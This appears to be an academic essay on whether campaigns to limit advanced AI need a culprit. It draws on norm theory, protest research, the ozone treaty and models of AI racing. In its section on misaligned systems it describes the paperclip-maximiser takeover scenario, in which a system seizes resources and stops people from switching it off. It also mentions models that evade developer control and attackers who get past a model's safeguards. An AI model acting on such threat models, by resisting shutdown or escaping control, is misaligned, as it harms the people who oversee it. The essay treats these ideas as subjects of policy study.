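# Who is to blame for an AI catastrophe? Diffuse causation and the missing culprit in campaigns to limit advanced AI

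## Why norm campaigns look for someone to blame

A norm campaign is an organised effort to win acceptance for a new norm, a shared standard of proper conduct for a particular kind of actor, such as states or companies. Such campaigners won protection for battlefield medics and votes for women, and in the 1990s they persuaded well over a hundred governments to give up anti-personnel land mines. Since 2023, scientists and advocacy groups have been trying to establish norms that would limit the most advanced AI systems, which they fear could kill enormous numbers of people or permanently escape human control.

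Earlier campaigners could usually blame someone specific, such as an army that laid mines or a parliament that excluded women. Many accounts of an AI catastrophe have no such culprit, because the harm results from competition among developers, many separate contributions, and system behaviour that nobody wanted. This makes it hard for would-be campaigners to decide whom to accuse, or whether to accuse anyone.

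### How people build a norm

Political scientists usually define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*). Unlike a habit, a norm carries a shared judgment about what people ought to do. An observer can detect it from what happens after a breach, when norm-breakers meet disapproval and start to explain themselves. In the 1990s, American officials kept explaining why their country still needed land mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink take this as a sign that the norm against mines already existed, since the officials would otherwise have had nothing to explain.

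Norm entrepreneurs are people who set out to create such a standard. The battle of Solferino in 1859 changed the life of Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker. He helped found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and through it he promoted the first Geneva Convention. At the time, commanders could treat captured enemy medical staff as spoils of war, so Dunant and his colleagues had to make an ordinary practice disgraceful.

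Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs persuade a first group of states. During the cascade, other states join quickly, partly because they want to look respectable. By the last stage, internalisation, hardly anyone debates the norm. The cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and many proposed norms never get that far. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, then spread to some forty-eight more within twenty years. The land-mine campaign moved much faster. It had the support of 60 states in May 1997, and 124 backed the Ottawa treaty that December, even though the United States stayed out.

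Norm campaigns rely a good deal on blame. The Red Cross collected information about violations of the Geneva Convention and published it to press the violators to comply. More generally, Finnemore and Sikkink observe that norm advocates point to gaps between what leaders say and what they do, and hold them personally responsible for the results. This method relies on leaders wanting to think well of themselves and wanting others to think well of them. It therefore needs someone to shame, such as the minister who signed an order, and it is much less clear how a campaigner could shame a market.

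### Catastrophic AI risk, in general use and in law

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or harm of similar scale. The companies most often mentioned in connection with it are frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

California's legislators wrote a narrower version of the idea into SB 53, a September 2025 law on frontier AI. According to the California Assembly analysis of the bill, "catastrophic risk" covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm summary, lists the routes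 that count, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of its developer's control.

Fifty casualties is a low bar for a catastrophe, but it is more telling that the definition ties the harm to an identifiable developer, its model and one incident. That is sensible drafting, since a court has to be able to apply the definition, but it makes a fairly short causal chain part of what the term means. A gradual loss of human control, spread over years and a dozen companies' products, would fit the definition badly.

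Norm entrepreneurs have been working on the larger risk for some time. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 research agenda, proposed studying them. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, lists several of their public calls: the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter for a pause in giant AI experiments, the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, and the March 2024 conclusion by scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety that "decisive action is required to avoid catastrophic global outcomes from AI". The scientists did not name a wrongdoer in that sentence. Those behind the pause letter came closer when they complained of laboratories locked in an out-of-control race, but that complaint covered several laboratories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Statement on AI Risk, so some of the most likely people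 to accuse were also raising the alarm.

None of this has yet produced a settled international standard. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that the main gap in global AI governance is the lack of red lines, above all for AI that people could neither control nor contain. Governments can, by contrast, apply existing human rights and product liability law to biased or unsafe products. The paper also describes a loss of momentum. Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes, and the organisers of the 2025 summit replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action". Many attendees compared that meeting to a trade show. A norm against uncontrollable AI is still in the emergence stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme, where persuasion matters most.

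### Keck and Sikkink on short causal chains

The best-known account of what makes persuasion succeed at that stage is *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by the American political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. They studied networks of activists who work across borders on human rights, the environment and violence against women, and found that the most effective campaigns often concerned either legal equality of opportunity or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short and clear causal chain leads to a responsible party.

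Keck and Sikkink illustrate the point about causal chains with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Activists convinced people that the World Bank was responsible for the damage done by projects it directly funded. They found it harder to hold the IMF responsible for hunger or food riots, because the path from a loan negotiation to an empty shop is longer and mostly out of sight. Keck and Sikkink draw here on the political scientist Deborah Stone, who uses the term "causal story" for an account of both what caused a problem and who is responsible for it.

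A contrast between intentional and structural causes underlies the length of the chain. Keck and Sikkink argue that activists can work with a problem they can trace to the deliberate actions of identifiable people in a way they cannot if its causes are entirely structural. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) describes a structural example from the clothing trade in *Responsibility and Global Justice*. The American retailer J.C. Penney buys through an importer, who passes the specifications to a Philippine exporter, who hires a contractor, who organises subcontracting factories, which send some of the work out to people's homes. The retailer has more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Young argues that everyone in such a chain pursues ordinary goals under accepted rules, yet the seamstress at the bottom still typically works ten to sixteen hours a day in peak season.

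Keck and Sikkink thought campaigners could still tackle structural problems. In their view, activist networks were most creative when they found intentional framings for parts of these problems, which trace harm to someone's deliberate actions. A campaign against violence against women, for example, does not address all of patriarchy, but it picks out a part in which one person attacks another. This matters a great deal for AI because it describes a way to identify a culprit in a problem that was first described without one.

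For some AI norms, it is easy to identify who is to blame. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) discusses a norm against using language models for covert propaganda, which involves someone deciding to deceive the public and using a model to do it. Blame is harder to assign for a catastrophe, because the worst outcomes may involve no comparable decision.

### The argument in four steps

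Put Keck and Sikkink's finding next to the usual accounts of AI catastrophe and an argument follows.

1. A norm campaign needs a blameworthy actor and a clear wrongful act.
2. Accounts of AI catastrophe spread the causes over many actors, none of whom intends the result.
3. So no actor fits the role.
4. So a campaign against catastrophic AI risk must find a substitute target, an actor whom it accuses in place of the whole set of causes, or go without a culprit.

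The word "needs" in this argument is much stronger than Keck and Sikkink's claim, which was about what works best. Their second category, legal equality, has no condition about short causal chains, and Finnemore and Sikkink report that other scholars, including Richard Price, doubt that the nature of an issue explains a campaign's success. Young's case also raises doubts about the premise. Shoppers and retailers could say "with complete right", in her words, that the factory owners were the ones to blame, yet the anti-sweatshop movement's claims on shoppers and retailers still resonated.

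The third step also does not follow from the second. People can deserve blame for harm they never intended, as a drunk driver does after hitting someone, so the fact that nobody intends a catastrophe does not show that nobody fits the role of culprit. If the head of a company releases a system knowing that it might be uncontrollable, not wanting a disaster does not obviously clear them. Diffuse causation, in which many contributions produce an outcome and none looks decisive alone, makes such a charge harder to prove, but that does not settle whether the charge is false.

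### Cause, blame and repair

Much of the confusion here comes from the word "responsible", which can mean that someone caused the harm, is to blame for it, or should put it right.

*Brute Luck and Responsibility*, a paper in moral philosophy, gives an example of someone who causes harm without deserving blame. A person flicks a light switch that someone else has secretly rigged to a bomb, and the bomb explodes. The person who flicked the switch had no reason to expect this, and nobody would call them a murderer. Culpability, or blameworthiness, requires more than a causal role, usually knowledge, control and a wrongful choice.

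Who should repair the harm is a separate question. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes retrospective responsibility, where we judge people for what they have done, from prospective responsibility, which concerns the duties they have. Prospective responsibility can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when a lifeguard has a duty to rescue a swimmer whose danger the lifeguard did not cause.

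Climate change also has a vast number of contributors, and it has given philosophers some practice at separating these questions. Miller (2008), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, begins with the problem that if the duty to prevent dangerous warming falls on "human beings collectively", each person can pass it to the next, and nobody has anything definite to do. Miller accepts the principle that the polluter pays when a factory poisons a river, but sees a difficulty in applying it to historic emissions, because most of the emitters are dead and their descendants would have to pay. Under his main principle, equal sacrifice, societies that have overcome severe poverty, or could, should each bear the same cost per head in forgone economic growth, regardless of who is to blame.

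Young argues that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure has a duty to work to change it, even if they neither directed the process nor intended the outcome. Like Miller, she assigns responsibility without blame, but she keeps the link between contributing to a problem and having to repair it, which Miller loosens.

A chip manufacturer might help cause an AI catastrophe without being culpable. A government that has never trained a model might have the strongest duty to act, because it is able to. An activist who says that a company "is responsible" could mean that it is a cause, that it is culpable, or that it has a duty to act, and may win agreement on one of these and treat it as agreement on another. Campaigners without a culprit can still demand that a legislature pass a law, since this doesn't require accusing the legislators of anything. They do give up shaming, and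 how much that weakens their campaign depends on how far the first premise holds.

### Four tests for a substitute target

If campaigners decide to blame a particular company or state, they can judge that choice by whether the accusation is true, mobilises people, changes the target's conduct and reduces the total risk.

Land mines did well on all four. Particular armies laid particular mines. Campaigners had graphic photographs of the injured, which Price credits with mobilising support. Britain and France, both producers, came to support the treaty in mid-1997. And when an army stopped laying mines, there were generally fewer mines in the ground, because no rival was waiting to lay them in its place.

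That last condition may not hold for AI. If one frontier company held back, its customers could buy from a competitor and its engineers could go to work there. Replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing if one contributor stopped, can keep a change in the target's conduct from reducing the danger. An accurate accusation could then set off large protests and force a company to retreat, yet leave the world about as exposed as before. An exaggerated accusation may also draw a crowd, and even lower the risk for a while, but the accused has every reason to expose the exaggeration, and campaigners who have little power except persuasion need their credibility.

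## Does a campaign need a culprit?

Deborah Stone argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) that people can use argument to assign a culprit to a problem or to remove one. Keck and Sikkink took the idea of a causal story from her. The claim that a norm campaign needs a blameworthy actor and a clear wrongful act seems to imply instead that whether a problem has a culprit is fixed.

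### Stone's four causal stories

Stone sorts causal stories into four kinds, based on whether someone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the consequences. The examples in this table come from *Developing Causal Stories*, part of a public administration textbook.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful action | Intentional: a company keeps selling cigarettes after receiving evidence that they are harmful | Inadvertent: a law meant to close gaps in school achievement leads teachers to teach to the test |
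| Unguided action | Mechanical: an official applies a policy to the letter without using any discretion | Accidental: a hurricane or a flood |

The mechanical kind is the least obvious. Stone uses it for machines and other objects without a will that people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to bring about particular results, and for people who automatically carry out the will of others. An AI system that does what its developer trained it to do fits this description almost word for word. If the system does something else entirely, it belongs with the accidents, where Stone put weather, earthquakes and machines that run amok.

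Much political argument consists of moving a problem from one cell of this table to another. The accused usually prefer the accidental cell, because nobody is to blame for a hurricane, but they may settle for inadvertence. Their accusers try to show that the harm was intentional. Lung cancer can look like bad luck or the result of a private habit until evidence emerges that cigarette manufacturers knew about the harm and kept selling. The textbook counts this as an intentional cause, although the companies presumably meant to make money rather than to kill their customers. In practice, showing that somebody knew about a harm is often enough to move it into the intentional cell.

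After a false alarm in Hawaii, some of the blame shifted in the opposite direction, from a person to a machine. In 2018 the state warned residents and tourists of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An employee's error set off the alert, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it.

AI disasters could start in different cells. Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's records because of a fault that no reasonable test would have caught. That is an accident, although if the hospital had no backups, someone could blame the loss on carelessness. Now suppose that a company's own testers warn that a model evades control, and its executives release it anyway because a rival is about to launch. Nobody wanted the harm that follows, so the story begins as an inadvertent one, but campaigners can use the testers' warning to argue that the company knew of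 the danger, as critics of tobacco did with the evidence about cigarettes. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the cause is intentional, and the developer would prefer a story that blames only the terrorist. A campaigner who wants a norm for developers has to tell another story about the same deaths, in which the company carelessly or knowingly supplied the means.

Competition among developers is harder to classify. Stone recognised that some explanations attribute a problem to whole systems or institutions, with nobody in control of the result. She thought such explanations were of little use in politics, because with them there is nobody who could take responsibility and no obvious place to start fixing the problem.

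### Gamson on anger and "the system"

The American sociologist William Gamson offered an explanation for why such stories fail to move people. In his view, people join a movement when they share a collective action frame, a set of beliefs that makes acting together seem justified and worthwhile. *Talking Politics* (Gamson, 1992) gives these frames three components. Injustice is moral indignation at harm that people have caused. Agency is the belief that "we" can change the situation. Identity defines that "we", typically against a "they" with different interests or values. He argued that without an adversary, the target is likely to remain an abstraction, such as hunger or war.

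In a later chapter, *Constructing Social Protest*, Gamson explains that people's anger depends on what they blame. Rain that spoils a parade may seem dreadfully unfair, but it is foolish to be indignant at the weather, so people put up with it. If they trace their suffering to the malicious or selfish acts of identifiable people, they will almost certainly get angry. He calls a concrete target, even the wrong one, a necessary condition for an injustice frame.

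That is the strongest version of the premise in this literature, but Gamson requires much less of a target than culpability in the philosopher's sense. The target can be a corporation or a government agency. It need not be malicious, since selfishness, greed or indifference may be enough to make people indignant. It can also be under outside pressure, as long as it played some part in causing or continuing the harm. A company could therefore still be a target if it released a dangerous model and said that competition had forced it to.

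Blaming "the system", "society" or "human nature" leaves people out of the explanation, and those who attribute their troubles to impersonal forces learn to accept those troubles. Gamson notes that this suits anyone who wants to prevent protest. Critics of the system may describe structural causes accurately and still leave their audience as resigned as a defender of the system would.

Focusing on human culprits can be worse than naming none, because campaigners may exaggerate their power and direct anger at whoever is easiest to dislike. Gamson found an example in media discourse on the declining American steel industry, which presented the public with two targets, the Japanese for taking American jobs and Ralph Nader's consumer movement for forcing expensive safety regulations on industry. It left out the steel companies' own decisions to disinvest. Gamson advises choosing concrete targets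 that have a real connection to the broader forces and can affect them. For AI, this would favour a company or official whose decisions influence the whole industry over one who is merely easy to dislike.

Reporters can help campaigners find a target, because news stories are usually built around characters. But a vivid case may distract from the policy behind it. Gamson cites experiments in which the political scientist Shanto Iyengar varied the format of television reports. Viewers who saw an issue presented as a particular case or event were less likely to hold public officials accountable for it than viewers who saw general conditions and statistics. A news report about one chatbot's terrible advice might therefore make people very angry without leading them to put much pressure on legislators.

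The history of nuclear power complicates Gamson's claim. He found very little of the injustice theme in media discourse on nuclear power, yet tens of thousands of Americans marched against it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Activists may simply have supplied the culprits that journalists left out, since Gamson says that all three components are easy to find in movements' own pamphlets and speeches. Even so, a movement evidently does not need the press to name a culprit.

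### What protesters repeat

Gamson's view is close to the standard one. In their summary of work on what makes a frame successful, Polletta and Chen (2011) list a clear "we" who suffer the injustice and an obvious "they" who are responsible for it. For a long time, scholars inferred this from what movements said and whether they grew, without asking the people who took part.

In *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, Ketelaars (2016) studied 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and Britain between 2009 and 2012, more than half of them against austerity. She and her colleagues split each demonstration's official platform into separate claims, of which 186 assigned blame. They sorted these by whether the organisers blamed a specific actor (such as a minister or a party), a general one (such as "banks" or "world leaders") or an abstract cause (such as privatisation or people's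 attitudes). They then compared the platforms with written answers from 5,495 participants, who had explained in their own words why they came, who or what was to blame, and what should happen next.

On average, 35% of participants repeated an organiser's claim if it blamed a specific actor, compared with 22% if it blamed a general actor and 13% if it blamed an abstract cause. These estimates account for the issue, the country and how prominently the organisers displayed the claim.

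This is good evidence that people remember specific blame, but weaker evidence that specific blame leads them to protest. Everyone in the sample was already at a demonstration, and the researchers had picked the most visible demonstrations, which were mostly successful. Respondents may also have named a minister just because a name is easier to write on a questionnaire than a theory of the economy.

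The same data are evidence that a campaign does not need a culprit. Of the 186 claims that assigned blame, about a third blamed an abstract cause, and people still marched under them. At the anti-discrimination demonstrations, abstract causes received 41.5% of the blame in the average platform, more than specific actors did. The organisers often blamed both, complaining about hostile attitudes in general and a far-right party in particular.

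Environmental protests are probably the closest of Ketelaars's cases to a campaign about AI, since they also deal with technical and rather distant dangers. Their organisers blamed specific organisations about as often as the anti-austerity groups did. Yet, other things being equal, their participants repeated whatever blame the organisers assigned about 43% less often. The sample includes only four environmental demonstrations, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an AI campaign would gain less from naming a company than the students and public-sector workers gained from naming a minister.

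### Blame in the laboratory

Unlike a street survey, an experiment can isolate the effect of identifying someone. People are known to give more generously to a specific victim than to a statistical one, and Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, found a similar effect for punishment. People punished an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an equivalent unidentified one, even when the identification told them nothing meaningful about the person. Participants' self-reported anger accounted for the difference, which is roughly what Gamson would predict.

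Later research has not always agreed. *What's in a Name?* describes three experiments on sexual harassment with 3,988 participants. People who learned an alleged offender's first name thought him more credible, more moral and less to blame than an unnamed one, and fewer of them saw the case as harassment. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, a plan for a further study, describes the existing results as mixed and proposes that the effect depends on the punisher's role in the original offence.

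Perspective seems to explain some of the conflict. Psychologists have found that identifying a wrongdoer increases anger in people who take the injured party's side and pity in people who take the wrongdoer's. It also matters whether people accept that someone did wrong. Small and Loewenstein's participants were judging wrongdoers, whereas in a harassment case people may doubt that anyone did wrong, and a name can make the accused seem like an ordinary person who deserves a hearing. The head of an AI company who gives thoughtful interviews about the dangers of AI could benefit in the same way, so campaigners who single out an executive risk making the public like that person.

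People who blame five companies for a catastrophe may assign each of them more than a fifth of the responsibility. In a 2011 paper, *Responsibility Is Divisible by Two, but Not by Three or Four*, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that participants split responsibility fairly neatly between two people, but that with larger groups the individual shares added up to more than the whole. A campaign that accuses three frontier AI companies could therefore add a fourth without necessarily reducing the blame on the others by much.

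By contrast, participants in experiments held people less responsible the more easily someone else could have taken their place. So when an AI company argues that a competitor would have built the same system, it is using an excuse that people partly accept in ordinary moral judgment. The experiments measure only how people assign responsibility, not whether they should accept the excuse.

People can also feel less outrage when a machine causes the harm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked people about companies whose hiring discriminated against women. Participants were less outraged, and less inclined to hold the company responsible, when an algorithm rather than a person had made the decisions. This was largely because they did not see an algorithm as motivated by prejudice.

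Discrimination in hiring is very different from a catastrophe, and mass deaths would presumably provoke outrage whatever caused them. But a norm campaign has to work before the catastrophe, using smaller incidents and warnings, and the finding is discouraging for those. If a model causes harm in a way that nobody designed, campaigners who talk mainly about the model will provoke less anger than they could, so they would do better to talk about the people who decided to release it.

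### What advocacy organisations look for

A campaign needs more than public anger. New issues usually reach the international agenda with the help of a few powerful organisations that scholars call gatekeepers, such as Human Rights Watch or Amnesty International. Their support makes other groups and governments take notice.

To find out how such organisations choose their issues, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, held a series of focus groups with practitioners in human security, the field concerned with protecting people, as distinct from states, from violence and deprivation. The practitioners' explanations fell into five sets:

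- the attributes of the norm entrepreneur who is promoting the issue
- the attributes of the organisation that might adopt it
- the broader political context
- the attributes of the issue itself
- relations within the network of organisations

When the practitioners turned to specific candidate issues, they brought up the last two much more consistently than the others.

Whether there is a culprit is one of an issue's attributes. Charli Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes*, from the same year, describes the attributes gatekeepers like to see. E-International Relations' *Review* of the book lists them as an obviously vulnerable victim and an obviously guilty perpetrator, a clearly constructed problem with a credible solution, and emotional appeal. A guilty perpetrator therefore improves an issue's chances, but an issue that has one can still fail because it clashes with the network's existing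 work.

Both difficulties arose in the campaign against infant male circumcision, one of Carpenter's main cases. Its activists presented the practice as a violation of human rights, which implies a violator, and the apparent violators were the children's parents. This accusation was awkward because parents who have a son circumcised are numerous and generally believe they are doing right by him. The causal chain from a parent's decision to a child's body was about as short as one can be, but few people wanted to condemn the parents.

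The campaign's failure can't be put down to this alone. Amnesty International found the issue difficult to adopt without medical proof that the procedure was harmful. The World Health Organization and the UN's AIDS programme were promoting male circumcision to reduce the spread of HIV, so the campaign contradicted a major public health effort. It also competed for attention with the campaign against female genital mutilation, which most people considered much more serious. With so many obstacles, nobody can say how the campaign would have fared with a more convenient perpetrator.

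The case does show that identifying who did something is not enough, because the audience must also be willing to call that person a wrongdoer. The heads of AI companies are easier to accuse than parents, but some of their employees and the hundreds of millions of people who use their products may be about as hard to accuse.

Carpenter's two other cases fit the premise less well. The Campaign for Innocent Victims in Conflict asked armies to help civilians they had harmed in lawful fighting. Its founder, the American aid worker Marla Ruzicka, persuaded Congress to provide money for victims in Afghanistan and Iraq. The campaign said clearly who had caused the harm, but it did not need to show that anyone had committed a crime, and it might well have lost the army's cooperation if it had made an accusation. The campaign against "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without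 human control, had even less of a culprit when Human Rights Watch took it up in 2012. It was trying to prevent such weapons, so it could not yet point to a victim or to an army that had used them.

This evidence is limited because practitioners may not know exactly why their organisations made a choice, or may prefer to give a respectable reason for it. But it comes from the people who decide which causes get staff and a budget, and they did not require a cause to have a perpetrator.

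### The ozone treaty

The best counterexample to the premise is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty under which governments cut and eventually phased out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Chemists developed the worst of these chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons or CFCs, around 1930 as a safer replacement for toxic or flammable refrigerants, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, worked out that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer. Almost everyone who owned a refrigerator or used a can of deodorant had contributed a little to the damage, and nobody had meant to. In Stone's table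 this is an inadvertent cause, and it is an extremely diffuse one.

Governments acted all the same. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, while researchers were still arguing about what had caused it, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Every member state of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

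The treaty did not depend on finding anyone guilty. Industrialised countries, which had released most of the gases, made their cuts first. Developing countries got ten more years, and from 1990 a fund helped with their costs. The parties also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. This solved much of the replaceability problem, because a manufacturer could not simply move production to one of those countries and sell from there.

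Blame did play some part. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had disputed the science for years, but in the 1970s it had promised to stop production if the chemicals proved dangerous to health. Early in 1988 three US senators asked the company to keep its promise, and its chairman refused. Within weeks, after a new scientific assessment, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. This looks like a small success for shaming, although the new evidence and the prospect of selling substitutes surely influenced the decision too. But governments had already signed the treaty the year before.

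Members of the public helped with this too, though a defender of the premise might reply, with some truth, that it was mostly the work of scientists and diplomats, who had no need for mass protests. American shoppers turned away from aerosol sprays in the mid-1970s, before the government banned most uses of CFCs in them in 1978. They had heard that the sprays might be dangerous and could buy roll-on deodorant instead, so they didn't have to hate anyone to switch.

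So a new norm does not require a culprit, and the first premise is false as it stands. But campaigners would lose something by doing without one. Ketelaars's protesters repeated specific blame more than twice as often as abstract blame, and the gatekeepers in Carpenter's research preferred issues with a guilty party. Gamson's "necessary condition" is plausible as a claim about righteous anger, but campaigns vary widely in how much anger they need.

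A campaign against catastrophic AI risk probably needs more public pressure than the ozone campaign did. Scientists could measure ozone loss as it happened, but the worst AI outcomes might not be measurable in that way until it was too late to prevent them. CFC makers could also switch to other chemicals that kept food just as cold. A frontier company that stops building the most capable models has no harmless substitute of equal value to sell, so it has far more reason to resist. Diplomats and experts could settle the ozone problem largely among themselves because concessions cost the industry fairly little. If concessions on AI are expensive, governments will need much stronger public pressure before they insist on them, and a believable culprit is one of the better-tested ways to create that pressure.

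## How AI catastrophe stories spread the causes

Whether an AI catastrophe has a believable culprit depends on the kind of catastrophe. The argument's second premise is that accounts of AI catastrophe spread the causes over many actors, none of whom intends the result. That fairly describes some accounts, but others involve a single company or a person who sets out to kill.

### Critch and Russell's decision tree

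In *TASRA* (2023), the Berkeley computer scientists Critch and Russell sort society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. Their decision tree is modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers draw to check that they have not missed a way a machine could fail.

At the top of the tree is the question of whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, the harm belongs to Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". If there is one, the type depends on what the creators expected and wanted:

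- Type 2, bigger than expected: they expected no major effect on society, as when something leaks from a laboratory.
- Type 3, worse than expected: they expected a large effect, but not a harmful one.
- Type 4, wilful indifference: they foresaw a substantial risk to society and went ahead, usually for profit or influence, without wanting to hurt anyone.
- Type 5, criminal weaponisation: they were criminals who meant to do harm.
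- Type 6, state weaponisation: they meant to do harm and were acting for a government.

Five of the six types have an identifiable creator, but nobody knows how likely each type is, so we can't say how much of the risk is traceable. Not every creator is to blame, either. Those in a Type 2 story may be about as innocent as the person who flicked the rigged light switch, while those in a Type 4 story knew about the danger and chose to go ahead.

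Even then, the culprit's guilt may be hard to prove. Critch and Russell illustrate Type 4 with an imaginary company, X-corp, which uses automated tests to find product settings that attract more users. The tests lead to a strategy of causing problems between users that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of these employees gets an outside body to audit the company, but nobody can interpret the testing system, so the auditors find no conclusive evidence and the public has no way of knowing that X-corp is guilty.

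### Deliberate misuse

Misuse has the shortest causal chain. A developer releases a model that is very good at biology. Someone who wants to kill a great many people gets past its safeguards, uses it to design a pathogen, then makes and releases the pathogen. Each step involves a human choice, and the attacker's choices are plainly murderous. The design step is plausible. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) mentions that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals investigated whether AI drug discovery methods could produce toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX.

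This scenario has an obvious culprit, but blaming the attacker does little for a norm campaign, because nearly everyone already agrees that mass murder is wrong and terrorists rarely care about looking respectable. The remaining target is the company that supplied the model. Critch and Russell sort harms by the intentions of the technology's creators, so the company's part in the attack would probably count as Type 3 or Type 4, even though the attack was deliberate. If the attacker is a state, the task is more familiar to campaigners, who have shamed governments over weapons before.

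### One misaligned system

In the best-known story, one company builds one system that escapes its control. Kasirzadeh calls this "decisive" risk, because a single abrupt event settles humanity's fate, and traces it to one identifiable cause, the creation of a misaligned superintelligence. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and a superintelligence would outdo people at almost everything. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular. It goes roughly like this:

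1. A company builds a superintelligent system and tells it to make as many paperclips as possible.
2. The company connects the system to the outside world, where computers run most of the factories and power grids.
3. The system acquires more computing power and raw materials, because these help it make paperclips, and prevents people from switching it off, because then it could make no more.
4. Each gain makes it harder to stop, until it has taken the resources that people need to live.

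All the human choices come in the first two steps. A real company would presumably give a more sensible instruction, but it would still decide how to train the system, how much to test it and whether to release it if the tests looked bad. The second premise is therefore only half right. Nobody at the company intends the outcome, but the causes lie mostly within one organisation, whose executives could have stopped before the release.

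The same catastrophe could be Type 3 or Type 4 depending on whether the company's staff had warned of the danger, perhaps in only a few internal emails.

### Racing to be first

A company that released a system too early might say that its rivals left it no choice. When developers take more risks because they fear that others will get ahead, the competition is called race dynamics. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, describe it as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They believed that many AI companies would prefer to be more careful. But testing takes time and money, and a company that is careful on its own may lose the advantage of being first.

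Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the outcome depends on five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- *μ* is the importance of capability. When it is large, skill matters much more than willingness to take risks.
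- *s* is the level of safety that a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

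Suppose there are two teams, *μ* and *e* both equal 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level, *s*, by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth *s*, because the team's AI works with probability *s*, and losing is worth nothing, so the higher chance of winning is worth 0.01 × *s*. But the cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss as long as *s* is above 0.5, so both teams keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5. At that point, neither can do better by changing only its own safety level, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. Whoever wins then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

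Neither team gains anything from this. Each wins half the time, as it would have if both had kept full precautions and run no risk.

Adding teams raises the risk. With five, each team would have won only a fifth of the time, so its expected loss from the same cut in safety falls from 0.005 to 0.002. The teams keep cutting until safety is down to 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. In general, when nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. If the rivals are friendlier and enmity drops to 0.5, the risk falls from 80% to 60% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two.

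More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. Suppose that every team can see how capable the others are, and that *μ* and *e* are again 1. The most capable team wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead over the runner-up, which could otherwise overtake it by dropping all precautions. The lead averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The risk is therefore about 67% with two teams and 83% with five, compared with 50% and 80% when no team knew even its own capability. The risks are the same if each team knows only its own capability, in which case a weaker team takes fewer precautions.

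Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. A larger field then makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

The model is very simple, and real AI development may not have a finishing line. Askell and colleagues point out that companies could instead race indefinitely to stay ahead, and that the first company into a market often does worse than later ones that learn from it. They present the race as one of the more pessimistic possibilities. If being first is worth little, companies have less reason to cut corners, and competition is a weaker excuse for doing so.

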